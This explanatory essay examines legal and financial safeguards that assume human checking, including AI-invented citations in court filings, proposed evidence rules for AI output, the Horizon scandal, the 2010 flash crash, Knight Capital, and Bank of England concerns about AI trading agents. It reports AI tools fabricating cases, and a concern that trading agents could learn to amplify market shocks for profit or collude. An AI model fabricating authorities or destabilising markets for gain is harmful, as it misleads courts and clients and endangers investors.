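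Specialist software doesn't solve the problem. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a study by Varun Magesh and colleagues that found leading AI legal research tools invented material in 17% to 33% of their answers. The study tested products from 2024, which have presumably improved. Still, in April 2026 a federal appeals court dealt with a lawyer who had used CoCounsel, an AI tool from Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal research service Westlaw. Vaquill counted 117 cases involving lawyers in which the AI tool was named, and 30 to 40 of those involved a tool made for lawyers.

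These figures can't be turned into rates, because nobody knows how many briefs contain invented cases that went unnoticed, or how many AI-assisted briefs are fine. The database also mixes serious penalties with mild warnings. Of the 587 lawyer cases, only 116 led to a professional sanction and 158 to a payment. The median payment was $3,000.

That is a weak incentive to check. Suppose a brief cites 20 cases, and it takes ten minutes to look up each one and confirm that it supports the argument. The check takes three hours and twenty minutes, which is worth $1,000 at $300 an hour. When lawyers had to find the cases themselves to write a brief, they had already spent most of that time. Now the check is extra work that they can skip. A lawyer who cared only about money, and expected to pay $3,000 if caught, would skip it unless the chance of being caught was above one in three. Most lawyers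 also care about their reputation and their clients, and a few have lost far more than $3,000. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon case, the total came to $110,204. But the lawyer there had deleted the invented cases and left in the statements of law they were meant to support, which the court called a coverup. Several courts have said that they would have been more lenient if the lawyer had admitted the mistake, so some of the largest penalties are partly for lying about it.

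Case law is also the easiest thing to check, because anyone can look it up. KSL's *Lawyer cites fake witnesses in murder case and blames ChatGPT* reports that a defence lawyer in New Mexico appealed against a murder conviction with a brief containing invented police testimony and invented witnesses. Someone has to go through the record of that trial to discover such inventions.

### Judges who make the same mistake

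Rule 11 applies to lawyers and parties. Judges don't certify anything under it when they issue a ruling, and some rulings have also contained AI errors. In 2025 two federal judges, in New Jersey and Mississippi, withdrew faulty decisions after an intern or a law clerk had used a chatbot. Both told Senator Chuck Grassley, who had publicly criticised them, that the drafts had gone out before the usual review.

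Invented cases can also end up in a judge's order, because American trial judges often sign orders that the winning side has drafted. In *Shahid v. Esaam*, a Georgia divorce case, the trial judge signed an order, apparently drafted by the husband's lawyer, that relied on two cases that didn't exist. When the wife appealed and pointed out the fake cases, the lawyer responded with a brief that cited more of them. Georgia's Court of Appeals threw out the order in June 2025 and fined the lawyer $2,500.

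Charlotin lists several more examples from the spring of 2026. In *Payne v. State*, Georgia's Supreme Court set aside a trial court's order and suspended the prosecutor from appearing before it for six months. The database lists both the prosecutor and the trial judge as having relied on invented cases. In Québec, a court annulled an arbitrator's award that cited four cases and a scholarly work that did not exist. India's Supreme Court began looking into an insolvency tribunal's order after a company director's lawyer alleged that most of the judgments it cited were fake, though nobody has confirmed that AI was responsible.

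An invented case in a brief wastes the court's time, but one in a judgment can decide who wins, and later courts may cite it. Such judgments are still a very small share of the rulings judges issue every year. In most of them the appeal system worked, and another court corrected the mistake.

### Checks that share a tool

Courts have traditionally relied on the opposing lawyer, who has a strong incentive to find a careless lawyer's mistakes. The judge's staff then provide another check, as does a higher court if the loser appeals. This works well when the checkers make different mistakes. Suppose that the opposing lawyer, the judge's clerk and the appeal court each fail to notice one misdescribed case in ten. If their failures are unrelated, all three will miss only one in a thousand. But if they all ask the same program to summarise the case and accept its summary, a single misreading could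 get past all three, and the figure might approach one in ten.

This could happen, but there is little evidence yet of how often it does. The argument also applies much less to wholly invented cases, because a program can look up each citation in a database of real decisions without interpreting any of them. Charlotin has built a program that checks references automatically. If courts ran one on every brief, they could catch most invented cases at very little cost, whether or not the lawyers had checked them. A real case that doesn't support the lawyer's argument is much harder to catch, because someone has to read it. Charlotin's database records many of those as well.

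Opponents have a growing incentive to check each other's citations. Bloomberg Law reports that they now ask to be reimbursed for the cost of exposing an AI-tainted brief, and that an Illinois firm and one of its partners had to pay $59,500 to the firm that caught them. This helps only when there is a capable opponent. Someone without a lawyer may not know how to look up a case, and if both sides represent themselves, the court has to do all the checking. Judge Marina Garcia Marmolejo, who handles one of the busiest federal dockets in the country, in Laredo, Texas, received a brief that cited only one real case, which the other side had supplied. She complained of having "scant resources to spare ferreting out erroneous AI citations".

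### The Tenth Circuit's certificate

On 20 November 2026 the Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court in Denver, published a rule on filings prepared with AI. From the start of 2027, lawyers and self-represented parties must certify that a human has verified every authority and quotation. According to Henderson, the court can respond to a violation by treating the affected argument as abandoned, striking the document, or deciding or dismissing the appeal. It can also impose fines or make the offender pay some of the other side's legal fees.

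While the rule was still a draft, the clerk of the court, Chris Wolpert, acknowledged that lawyers already have to check their filings for accuracy, according to InternetUA's *У США юристів можуть зобов’язати перевіряти всі судові документи* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Reuters report. The court could already punish people, too. The Tenth Circuit's *Moore v. City of Del City* (2025) records that the court had ordered a self-represented woman to list the AI tools, prompts and outputs behind her brief and to explain why it shouldn't sanction her. In the Western District of Oklahoma's *Disclosure and Certification Requirements*, one trial judge in the same region introduces a similar requirement with the words "Consistent with Rule 11(b)".

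The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, proposed a rule requiring filers to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a human had reviewed the text for accuracy. The Volokh Conspiracy reprinted the draft. The court dropped the proposal in 2024 after lawyers objected that the existing rules were enough. In February 2026, still without such a rule, it fined a lawyer $2,500 for AI errors.

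The Tenth Circuit's rule therefore mostly restates the assumption. A lawyer who signs a brief without checking it can sign a certificate without checking it either, and Pfefferkorn predicted in 2025 that some would. The rule still has advantages. It will reach self-represented people who have never heard of Rule 11 and may not know that chatbots make things up. It also spares the court an argument about what counts as a "reasonable" inquiry, since a certificate covering a case that doesn't exist is plainly false. And losing an argument on appeal is a much bigger threat than a small fine, although it punishes the client for the lawyer's carelessness.

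To restore the assumption, a court would have to make checking part of the work of filing again. It could require every citation to include a working link to the decision in a recognised database. Whoever adds the links has to find the cases, as lawyers once did to write the citations. Paper copies would be less reliable, as *Mata* showed. Even links would prove only that a case exists, and a program could soon add those too. Other courts have so far preferred to write a duty to check into their rules. Florida's new rule requires filers to verify that authorities "exist and are accurately cited", according to UNC Law Library, and Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings* describes a similar duty backed by sanctions that can end a case.

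### Whether people will still be able to check

All these rules assume that the human reviewer is competent. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge questioned this kind of assumption in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants. Automation leaves people to watch the machine and step in when it goes wrong. That takes skill, which comes from regularly doing the work the machine now does. The first generation of supervisors manages because they learned the job by hand.

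In law, the worry is about young lawyers. A junior who spends years searching for cases reads hundreds that turn out to be irrelevant, and in doing so learns what a real argument in that field looks like. Someone who has only edited AI drafts could look up whether a case exists, but might not notice that a summary overstates what the court decided or that the most important case is missing. Reason's *AI-Generated Briefing Must Be Cite-Checked by Lawyer, Not Just a Paralegal* (2026) describes a requirement that presupposes lawyers can catch such problems, since there would be little reason to insist on a lawyer if checking only meant confirming that cases exist.

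The best-known evidence comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres who had started using AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the share in which these doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% before they started using AI to 22.4% afterwards. The study had no control group, so busier clinics or different patients could explain some of the fall. Spotting a shape on a screen is also very different from judging a legal argument.

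One reasonable argument against the worry is that hardly anyone missed the skill of using printed indexes when searchable databases replaced them. However, lawyers still had to read the cases they found in those databases. I expect the skill that matters to survive wherever lawyers keep reading cases, but nobody seems to have measured whether they do.

### Evidence that nobody can question

The second assumption is that a person who states a fact can be questioned about it in court. If a neighbour tells a police officer that she saw the defendant break a window, the officer normally can't repeat this in court to prove that it happened. That would be hearsay, a statement made outside the courtroom and offered as proof that it is true. The neighbour may have seen badly, misremembered, lied or meant something else, and the way to find out is for the other side to question her in court. Courts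 make exceptions for statements they have other reasons to trust, such as routine business records.

According to Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), Vanderbilt law professor Jeffrey Bellin argues that no American evidence rule squarely prevents an officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant did it. The hearsay rule covers statements by persons, and a chatbot is not a person.

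Expert witnesses face a separate test. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the judge must find that the expert's opinion will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts, and comes from reliable methods reliably applied. Since the Supreme Court's *Daubert* decision in 1993, judges have considered factors such as whether anyone has tested the method and how often it is wrong. An expert who relies on AI has to defend it under this test. But a party may offer AI evidence without calling an expert. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts these rules for the federal courts, gives the example of a facial recognition match presented by someone who only "pressed the button" and does not know how the system works.

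| Protection | Human source | AI output without an expert |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-examination | The witness answers the other side's questions | The operator can answer questions, but may not know how the program reached its result |
| Hearsay rule | Keeps out many second-hand statements | Does not clearly apply, because no person made the statement |
| Expert-reliability test | The judge examines the expert's methods | Does not clearly apply if no expert testifies |
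| Authentication | Someone shows that an item is what they say it is | Someone shows that the process gives accurate results, but to a lower standard than the expert test |

In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors violated a defendant's rights by having one forensic expert pass on the findings of another who didn't testify. A defendant can therefore insist on questioning the chemist who made the findings, but has no equivalent right when a program produced them.

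There are better ways to test software than cross-examination, though. An independent laboratory can run a face-matching program on thousands of photographs and count the errors, but nobody can repeat a robbery to measure how often a witness picks the right man. The courts lack a rule that requires laboratory tests of software before the jury sees its results.

### Proposed Rule 707

In May 2025 the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025) recommended publishing a draft of such a rule for comment. Rule 707 would have applied the Rule 702 test to "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert, if the same conclusion would have counted as expert testimony from a human. Of the 59 written comments submitted by the February 2026 deadline, three supported the draft as written, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it.

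Many critics thought proposed Rule 707 covered too much. The Washington Legal Foundation (WLF, 2026), a group that generally favours business, pointed out that a computer printout is literally "machine-generated evidence". Some critics also feared that the rule would have the opposite of its intended effect. WLF's *In re Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026) argues that the text would let in more unreliable testimony, and several commenters worried that a rule for AI evidence offered without an expert would encourage parties to stop calling experts.

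The sharpest disagreement was over whether the problem exists yet. The Justice Department told the committee that it had "yet to materialize in court" and that it would prefer no rule at all, because judges can already demand an expert when they need one. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender in Idaho, replied that defenders were already seeing such evidence. She distinguished between software that copies the contents of a phone and an AI tool that then works out from those contents who knew whom, which is an expert's job. Both sides have an interest in the outcome, since prosecutors would have to meet the new requirements more often and defendants would benefit from them. But an absence of reported disputes is weak evidence that the problem is rare, because many defence lawyers won't object if no rule gives them clear grounds to.

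The committee decided in May 2026 not to go ahead for now, and revised the draft. The new version covers only "artificial intelligence", requires advance notice to the other side, and ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the result. In exceptional cases, a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. If nobody can explain how a system reached its answer, the judge should usually exclude the answer unless an expert shows through such tests that the system is seldom wrong. The committee concedes that even then "the inability to cross-examine is a concern", and suggests warning juries that a machine's output can be mistaken.

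The committee is treating deepfakes, realistic recordings made with AI, even more cautiously. At present, a party can get a video before a jury by calling a witness who recognises the people in it, but that is little help if the video is a good fake. Another draft rule would make the party prove that a recording is more likely than not genuine, once the opponent has produced real evidence of fakery. The committee is keeping this draft in reserve because only 15 of the 931 federal judges who answered a survey had dealt with a deepfake dispute.

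Both drafts then went to a conference with technical experts and practising lawyers, which Lexvisio (2026) lists for 15 October. By early November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI rules project. Even if the committee revives Rule 707, the rule can't take effect for about three years, because each draft needs public comment and then approval from several bodies, including the Supreme Court.

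Bellin's simpler proposal is to extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI. Courts would then exclude them unless an exception applied, and lawyers would be working with rules they already know. The committee thinks hearsay law fits badly because its remedy is to bring in the speaker for questioning, and an AI system can't be cross-examined. That objection may be weaker than it looks, because hearsay law also covers speakers who are dead or missing, and it excludes their statements by default. The exceptions are a bigger problem. Courts trust a company's routine records partly because its employees have reason to keep them accurately, but the employees' incentives don't show whether the company's software works.

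### The Post Office's Horizon system

British courts have already trusted a computer system too readily, and it was an ordinary accounting system. From 1999 the Post Office installed Horizon, built by the company that became Fujitsu's British arm, in branches across the country. The sub-postmasters who ran local branches had to make good any shortfall in their accounts, and Horizon sometimes showed shortfalls that weren't real. Courts convicted more than 900 people of theft, false accounting and similar offences in cases that relied on its figures. The Post Office brought most of the prosecutions. Many of the accused pleaded guilty, often to avoid a more serious charge, so nobody tested the evidence against them at a trial.

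Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, a party who wanted to use a computer record in an English criminal case had to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault hadn't affected the record. A certificate from someone responsible for the computer was usually enough. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, recommended abolishing this requirement. It thought that modern systems were becoming too complicated for anyone to certify honestly, and that most computer errors were either obvious or caused by someone typing in the wrong data. Parliament agreed, and the repeal took effect in 2000.

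That left an old common-law presumption that a mechanical instrument was in working order unless there was evidence to the contrary. Applied to Horizon, it meant that a sub-postmaster had to produce some evidence of a fault, but the fault records belonged to the Post Office and Fujitsu.

This presumption can be dangerous even when the system is very reliable. In a network of 14,000 branches, a software fault might create a false shortfall in one branch out of 10,000 each month, while theft causes a real shortfall in one out of 5,000. Over a year there would be about 17 false shortfalls and 34 real ones. The software would be right 99.99% of the time, yet a third of the people under suspicion would be innocent. A court sees only the branches where the figures don't add up, so the system's general reliability is a poor guide to whether it was right about the defendant.

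In 2019 a High Court judge found that the early version of Horizon was "not remotely robust". The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and in May 2024 Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute.

The presumption made sense for the instruments it was first applied to. People tend to notice when a clock runs slow or traffic lights break, and an outsider can check the device against another one. Large accounting systems, however, had hidden faults in the 1990s just as they do now, and many programmers could have told the Law Commission so. For Horizon, then, the presumption belongs with the rules that never worked. It can fairly be described as a single old rule about machines that worked until software replaced clockwork, but nothing changed between the repeal and the prosecutions to make it false, because it was already false for systems like Horizon when lawmakers extended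 it to them.

The repealed certificate might not have helped much either. In 1993 the House of Lords had accepted a store detective's evidence that a shop's computerised tills were working, although she was no computer expert. A Post Office manager would probably have signed a certificate for Horizon in good faith, and it would have been worth about as much as a lawyer's signature on an unchecked brief. Questioning a witness wasn't enough on its own. At the trial of Seema Misra, a sub-postmistress who went to prison in 2010, the defence cross-examined a Fujitsu engineer, but a barrister advising the Post Office concluded three years later that the engineer had failed to disclose faults he knew about.

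The defendants did not have the list of known faults. A group of lawyers and computer scientists led by the barrister Paul Marshall has therefore proposed that anyone relying on a computer system should first disclose its error logs, known bugs and record of changes. If these raised a real doubt, that party would have to prove that the system was reliable. The revised American draft would not have covered Horizon even in an American court, because it applies to systems that make "predictions, recommendations or decisions", and Horizon was supposed to do little more than add up figures.

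From January to April 2025, Britain's Ministry of Justice asked for views on replacing the presumption in criminal cases. It suggested exempting evidence that a device merely records, such as text messages, photographs and breath-test readings, from the change so that routine prosecutions wouldn't need a software expert. The presumption was still law in England and Wales at the end of 2025.

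## Safeguards that assume people have time to step in

The Post Office prosecuted people on Horizon's figures for well over a decade, so there was plenty of time to stop the harm, though nobody did. In a financial market, software can do serious damage in minutes. Exchanges traditionally relied on people to limit such damage. Dealers traded when nobody else would, and exchanges halted trading during severe falls to give traders time to think. Both safeguards work only if prices fall slowly enough for people to react.

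### Dealers with a duty to trade

For most of the twentieth century, the New York Stock Exchange assigned each stock to a single dealer on its trading floor, called the specialist. Specialists matched other people's orders and traded with their own firm's money. They had to buy when there were too few buyers, and sell when there were too few sellers, so that the price moved in small steps. When ordinary buyers and sellers could trade with each other, specialists had to stay out of the trade.

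Specialists had a duty to supply liquidity, which means being willing to buy or sell when someone else wants to trade. In return they got a very good business, because most orders in the stock passed through them and they knew more than anyone else about who wanted to trade and at what price. The exchange could discipline a specialist who neglected the duty, or give the stock to another firm, so a specialist who stopped buying a falling stock might save money that afternoon but risked losing the whole business.

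The duty was only to slow a fall, and no dealer had enough money to do even that for long if everyone was selling. On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones index of 30 large American companies fell by 22.6%, still its largest one-day percentage fall. A presidential task force led by Nicholas Brady found that some specialists had kept buying while others had sold. On Nasdaq, a rival market where several dealers competed in each stock, many dealers stopped answering their phones.

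Computers contributed to the selling even in 1987. Some large investors used "portfolio insurance", a formula for selling more as prices fell. *Intelligent financial system* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2024) links early rule-based trading programs to herding and cascades of selling in that year's crash.

### Market-wide halts

The Brady task force recommended "circuit breakers", and the exchanges introduced them in October 1988. All trading in shares would stop for an hour if the Dow fell 250 points in a day, and for two hours if it fell 400. Low prices attract buyers, and a halt would give them the time they need to hear about the fall, find out whether there is a good reason for it, and raise money.

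Before 2010 the halts had only one real test. On 27 October 1997 the Dow fell 350 points, which by then was the first threshold, and trading stopped for half an hour. When it restarted, prices fell to the second threshold within another half hour, and the market closed early. Some economists think an approaching halt makes people sell sooner because they fear being locked in. That may have happened here, but one afternoon is too little evidence to establish it.

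The Dow had lost only about 7%, which many people thought was too little to justify closing the market. From 1998 the exchanges therefore set the thresholds at 10%, 20% and 30%. They also decided that a 10% fall after 2:30 pm would not stop trading, because the market closes at 4 pm.

| Safeguard | Who supplies liquidity | What they risk by leaving | How fast prices fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dealer duties | One known firm for each stock | A privileged and profitable business | Slowly enough for a person on the trading floor to set each new price |
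| Market-wide halts | Dealers and investors who will return after a pause | Very little, so the halt has to give them a reason to come back | Over hours, so that the index reaches the threshold before most of the damage |

### Fast firms replace the dealers

In 2001 American exchanges switched from pricing shares in sixteenths of a dollar to pricing them in cents. This cut the earnings of dealers, who make their money on the gap between their buying and selling prices. Federal rules that took full effect in 2007 then helped electronic exchanges compete for orders. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, described the results in its January 2010 *Concept Release on Equity Market Structure*. Between January 2005 and October 2009, the New York Stock Exchange's share of trading in its own stocks fell from 79% to 25%, and the average time it took to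 carry out a small order fell from 10.1 seconds to 0.7 seconds.

In 2008 the exchange replaced its specialists with "designated market makers", who had lighter duties and no advance look at orders. By then high-frequency traders were doing much of the specialists' old job. These firms use programs that buy and sell shares thousands of times a day, hold them for seconds or minutes, and try to end the day with almost none. The SEC cited estimates that these firms accounted for at least half of all share trading.

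In normal times this probably benefited investors, because competition between fast firms made trading cheaper. But most of these firms had no duty to keep trading when prices fell, and no special status to lose if they stopped.

Some firms registered as market makers, which obliged them to offer to buy and sell at all times. A firm that didn't want to trade could comply with a "stub quote", such as an offer to buy at one cent or to sell at $100,000. Nobody expected anyone to accept these offers. A human broker who saw a best offer of one cent for a $40 share would have assumed it was a mistake and waited, but a program that sends each order to the best available price would sell for a cent.

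### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The main account of what happened next is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, which the staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) published that September. It begins with trading in the E-mini, a futures contract that lets investors bet on or insure against changes in the S&P 500 index of large American companies.

Investors were already nervous about Greece's debts. The total value of offers to buy the E-mini had dropped from nearly $6 billion early that morning to $2.65 billion by 2:30 pm.

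- At 2:32 pm, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in its shares. The program aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts that everyone had traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.
- High-frequency traders and other dealers bought many of the first contracts. Between 2:41 and 2:44 the high-frequency traders began selling theirs again, and the E-mini fell by about 3%.
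- In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, high-frequency traders bought and sold more than 27,000 contracts, mostly passing them to each other, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200. Offers to buy had shrunk to about $58 million, and the price fell another 1.7% in 15 seconds.
- At 2:45:28, the Chicago exchange's computers automatically paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. The price steadied after trading restarted, and soon began to recover.
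- Many individual stocks kept falling. Trading firms had set their own systems to pause after sharp price movements so that staff could check whether the data were right. With so many firms out of the market, some sell orders reached the stub quotes.

The mutual fund company had tied its selling to the volume of trading, presumably because heavy trading usually means plenty of buyers. That afternoon, volume rose partly because fast traders were passing the same contracts around, so the program sold faster even though few new buyers had appeared. The sale took about 20 minutes. An earlier sale of similar size by the same company had taken more than five hours, but people did some of the trading in that sale, and the programs took account of price and time.

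The firms' internal pauses were also sensible safeguards, because a firm that keeps trading on faulty prices can go bankrupt. But each firm set up its pause assuming that others would keep trading, and when many paused at once, they made the crash worse.

Shares in the consulting company Accenture sold for a cent, and a few shares in the auction house Sotheby's sold for almost $100,000 each. That evening the exchanges agreed to cancel every trade priced at least 60% away from the 2:40 pm level, which covered more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities. The cut-off was somewhat arbitrary, as someone who had sold at a 55% loss got nothing back. The possibility of cancellation had also given firms a reason to stay out of the market, because a firm that buys a cheap share and sells something else to balance the risk is left with only the sale if the exchange cancels the purchase.

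The stub quotes affected a small part of the market. Between 2:40 and 3:00 pm, more than 98% of shares traded within 10% of their 2:40 price. The Dow recovered most of the sudden drop within about 20 minutes and ended the day down 3.2%.

The market-wide halt never took effect. At its lowest point the Dow was down 998.5 points, or about 9.2%, short of that quarter's 10% threshold of 1,050 points. Trading would have continued even if the Dow had reached the threshold, because it was after 2:30 pm. The New York Stock Exchange had a separate mechanism that slowed its own trading in a stock after a sharp move, but other exchanges could keep trading the same stock.

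How far prices fall before people intervene is roughly the speed of the fall multiplied by the time people take to react. In 1987 the Dow fell 22.6% in six and a half hours, an average of about 0.06% a minute, so a ten-minute delay meant a further fall of about 0.6%. Prices fell much faster than that at the end of the day, but people still had time to talk to each other. In 2010 the E-mini fell 1.7% in 15 seconds, a rate of 6.8% a minute, and the worst was over within ten minutes.

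The halt therefore fits most of the definition of a failed assumption. Everyone obeyed the rule, but it did nothing because a crash could now start and finish within minutes. It's less clear that the halt had ever worked, since its one earlier test went badly. The dealer duties had failed differently, after regulators and exchanges opened the market to competitors without those duties and then relaxed the duties themselves.

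The five-second pause in Chicago suggests that an automatic safeguard can work at a speed where people can't, since programs can send new orders in five seconds but a person hardly has time to read a headline. However, the price might have recovered without the pause.

### Arguments over the cause

CME Group, which owns the Chicago exchange, objected to the emphasis on the mutual fund company, noting that the company's sale made up only 1.3% of the day's trading in the E-mini and less than 9% of trading during the sale. By the staff report's own figures, the program had sold only about 35,000 of its 75,000 contracts when the price hit its low. But a share of total volume can understate a seller's importance, as the fast traders' 27,000 contracts show. The amount sold compared with how much investors who intended to keep the contracts were willing to buy matters more.

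Researchers also disagree about the high-frequency traders. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017), in *The Flash Crash*, used records of every E-mini trade on 6 May and the three days before it, and found that these traders' pattern of trading did not change when prices fell. This is evidence against the idea that these firms started the crash or suddenly abandoned the E-mini. It also shows how different these firms were from specialists. Together they normally held only a few thousand contracts and sold as soon as they had more, and they did the same when someone wanted to sell 75,000.

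Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2011) argued in *The Microstructure of the "Flash Crash"* that fast traders played a more active role in the crash. In their account, dealers lost money to better-informed traders for hours until the losses drove the dealers out of the market. By their calculation, a measure of the danger to dealers was already unusually high before the crash. Andersen and Bondarenko (2014) recalculated the measure in *VPIN and the Flash Crash* and found that it peaked only after the crash, which would make it useless as a warning.

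Brogaard and colleagues (2018) studied many smaller episodes in *High Frequency Trading and Extreme Price Movements*. When a single stock plunged, high-frequency traders usually bought it. When several stocks plunged at once, they were more likely to add to the selling. So they supply liquidity fairly reliably until the whole market is in trouble, which is when the specialists' duty mattered most.

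In 2015 the US government alleged that Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London, was also at least partly responsible for the crash. He had been "spoofing", which means placing large orders and cancelling them before anyone can accept, to give other traders a false impression of supply or demand. The CFTC alleged that on 6 May his fake orders made up between 20% and 29% of all offers to sell the E-mini. He pleaded guilty in 2016 to spoofing and wire fraud.

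In *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction*, Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin consider it highly unlikely that Sarao caused the crash. They blame the state of the market that day and the way the mutual fund company sold its contracts. Sarao also spoofed on many other days when there was no crash, and he had switched off his program a few minutes before the steepest part of the fall. He probably made a fragile market slightly worse. Whoever was to blame, regulators took almost five months to publish their explanation and another five years to charge Sarao, so nobody could have worked out the cause in time to respond to it.

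### Knight Capital

Two years later, Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of American share trading, was nearly destroyed by its own faulty software. The SEC described the events in an October 2013 order against the company.

Knight had written new software to take part in a New York Stock Exchange program for small investors, which was due to start on 1 August 2012. The software ran on eight servers, but a technician forgot to copy the new code to one of them. That server still had old code called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg split a customer's order into smaller ones and kept sending them until it had filled the whole order. In 2005 Knight had moved the part of the software that counted completed trades, and hadn't checked whether Power Peg still worked. After that change, Power Peg would keep sending orders even when the customer's order had been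 filled.

The new software used the same signal that had once switched on Power Peg. When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the customers' orders correctly, but the eighth started sending out orders continuously. In about 45 minutes, while trying to fill 212 customer orders, Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. Getting rid of these positions cost it more than $460 million, or about $10 million for each minute of the fault. Knight survived that week only because other firms invested $400 million, and a competitor acquired it the following year.

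Knight mainly monitored its risk on a screen that showed its positions after it had traded. Somebody had to look at the screen, realise that the figures were wrong and tell someone else to act. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but the screen didn't display it, and nothing stopped the company from trading when the account went over. If the positions built up at a steady rate, the account passed its limit within the first second.

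The staff did have a warning. Starting at 8:01 am, before the market opened, Knight's systems sent 97 automatic emails that mentioned Power Peg. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

People did step in, but they made things worse. They guessed that the new code was at fault and removed it from the seven servers where it was working, so those servers started running Power Peg as well. If they had had a few quiet hours, they would probably have found the real problem.

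Knight is only partly an example of a failed assumption, because the company also broke a public rule. The rule, adopted after the flash crash, required automatic checks on orders before they reached the market, and the SEC fined Knight $12 million for breaking it. Such checks would probably have prevented most of the loss. The assumption failed inside the company, where the safeguard was a person watching a screen. This had made sense when people typed in the orders, but a person could not keep up with 4 million trades in 45 minutes.

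### The Bank of England's warnings

The programs in both cases followed fixed instructions. The Bank of England is concerned about AI agents, which can choose what to do and might all make the same choice at once.

In November 2026 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for risks to the whole British financial system, discussed what might happen if many AI agents responded to similar information. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the committee expects widespread use of such agents to make deposits and investments move faster. Banks and regulators could then have less time to respond, even if every agent was doing what its owner intended.

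Suppose 100 funds each have a one-in-ten chance of selling their shares on a given day. If they decide independently, more than 20 will sell on fewer than one day in a thousand. If they all follow the same AI model, all 100 will sell on one day in ten. Each fund sells just as often in both cases, but when they all sell at once, there may be nobody left to buy.

Jonathan Hall, an outside member of the committee, has also described a more troubling possibility, in which a program makes money by causing instability. He said in May 2024 that neural networks "could learn the value of actively amplifying an external shock" (Milliken, 2024, *Bank of England policymaker sees risk AI traders may stoke shocks*). For example, a program that had bet on falling prices might learn that selling more during a fall increased its profit. Making programs more varied might help when they amplify a shock by accident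 because they react alike, but it would not stop a program that profits from the instability.

Hall seems to have become more worried. In October 2025 he told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that point (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). By November 2026 he was warning that trading agents could threaten liquidity, amplify volatility and collude (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

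Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, thinks it is unlikely to be realistic to have a human in the loop for everything AI agents do, according to Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules*. The Bank is working with the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, and Germany's Bundesbank to find out whether agents would herd. They are also considering circuit breakers or emergency "kill switches" that would limit or stop trading across the market, according to a Chinese-language report, 信報財經新聞's *AI丨英央行官員:智能體興起或引發市場崩盤* (2026).

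A kill switch would have some of the same problems as the halts of 1988. If a person has to press it, they may do so too late. If it works automatically, it will also stop trading when prices are falling for a good reason. After either kind of halt, somebody has to want to buy. A pause gives human investors time to reconsider, but identical agents with the same information might sell again.

### Observed and simulated evidence

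Software can act faster than the people in charge of it can respond, as happened in 2010 and at Knight. Investors with similar strategies can also worsen a fall in prices, even without AI. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) reports that hedge funds in many government bond markets use borrowed money to pursue similar strategies. It cites market intelligence that French government bond yields rose partly because hedge funds were reducing these positions, but so far the disruption has not spread much to other markets.

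Direct evidence about AI agents is much scarcer. In a survey that the Bank and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority published in October 2026, 80% of the financial firms that answered in full used agents to support decisions that people still controlled. At 46% of the firms, agents could take actions within set restrictions. Another category, "conditional autonomy", applied to agents at 22% of firms, and only 2% had given any agent broad autonomy. These figures cover all kinds of work, so they don't show how many agents trade. Business Quarter reports that the committee thinks agents have seen limited use so far in systemically important functions.

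The evidence that agents might trade well, or might herd, comes mostly from simulations. PYMNTS's *JPMorgan AI Agents Beat Traditional Investment Portfolios in Historical Simulations* (2026) reports that eight of the bank's agents outperformed both a standard mix of 60% shares and 40% bonds and the bank's own rules-based model. This may encourage more firms to try such agents. But a historical simulation uses fixed prices, so it can't show what happens when the agents' own selling pushes prices down. The models' training data may also have included accounts of crashes from the simulated period.

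The Bank's Project Logos, which it runs with the Bank for International Settlements, is more suitable because AI agents manage portfolios in a simulated market. Its results will still depend on how many different models the researchers include and what instructions they give them. If every agent uses the same model and instructions, herding is much more likely than in a real market.

*Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025) gives some reason for optimism. It repeated classic herding experiments with language models in place of people. The models copied other traders less than humans did and relied more on their own information, although they did herd when told to maximise profit and herding was the best strategy. This only partly answers the Bank's concern, because agents can act alike without copying each other. For example, two copies of the same model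 can both sell in response to the same news.

| Claim | Observed in real markets | Simulated or argued |
|---|---|---|
| Trading software can do damage before people can stop it | Yes, in 2010 and at Knight | |
| Investors with similar strategies can make a fall worse | Yes, in 1987 and probably in French bonds in 2026 | |
| Financial firms let AI agents act without approval of each step | Yes, but the survey doesn't separate trading from other work | |
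| AI agents can beat standard portfolios | | JPMorgan's historical simulations |
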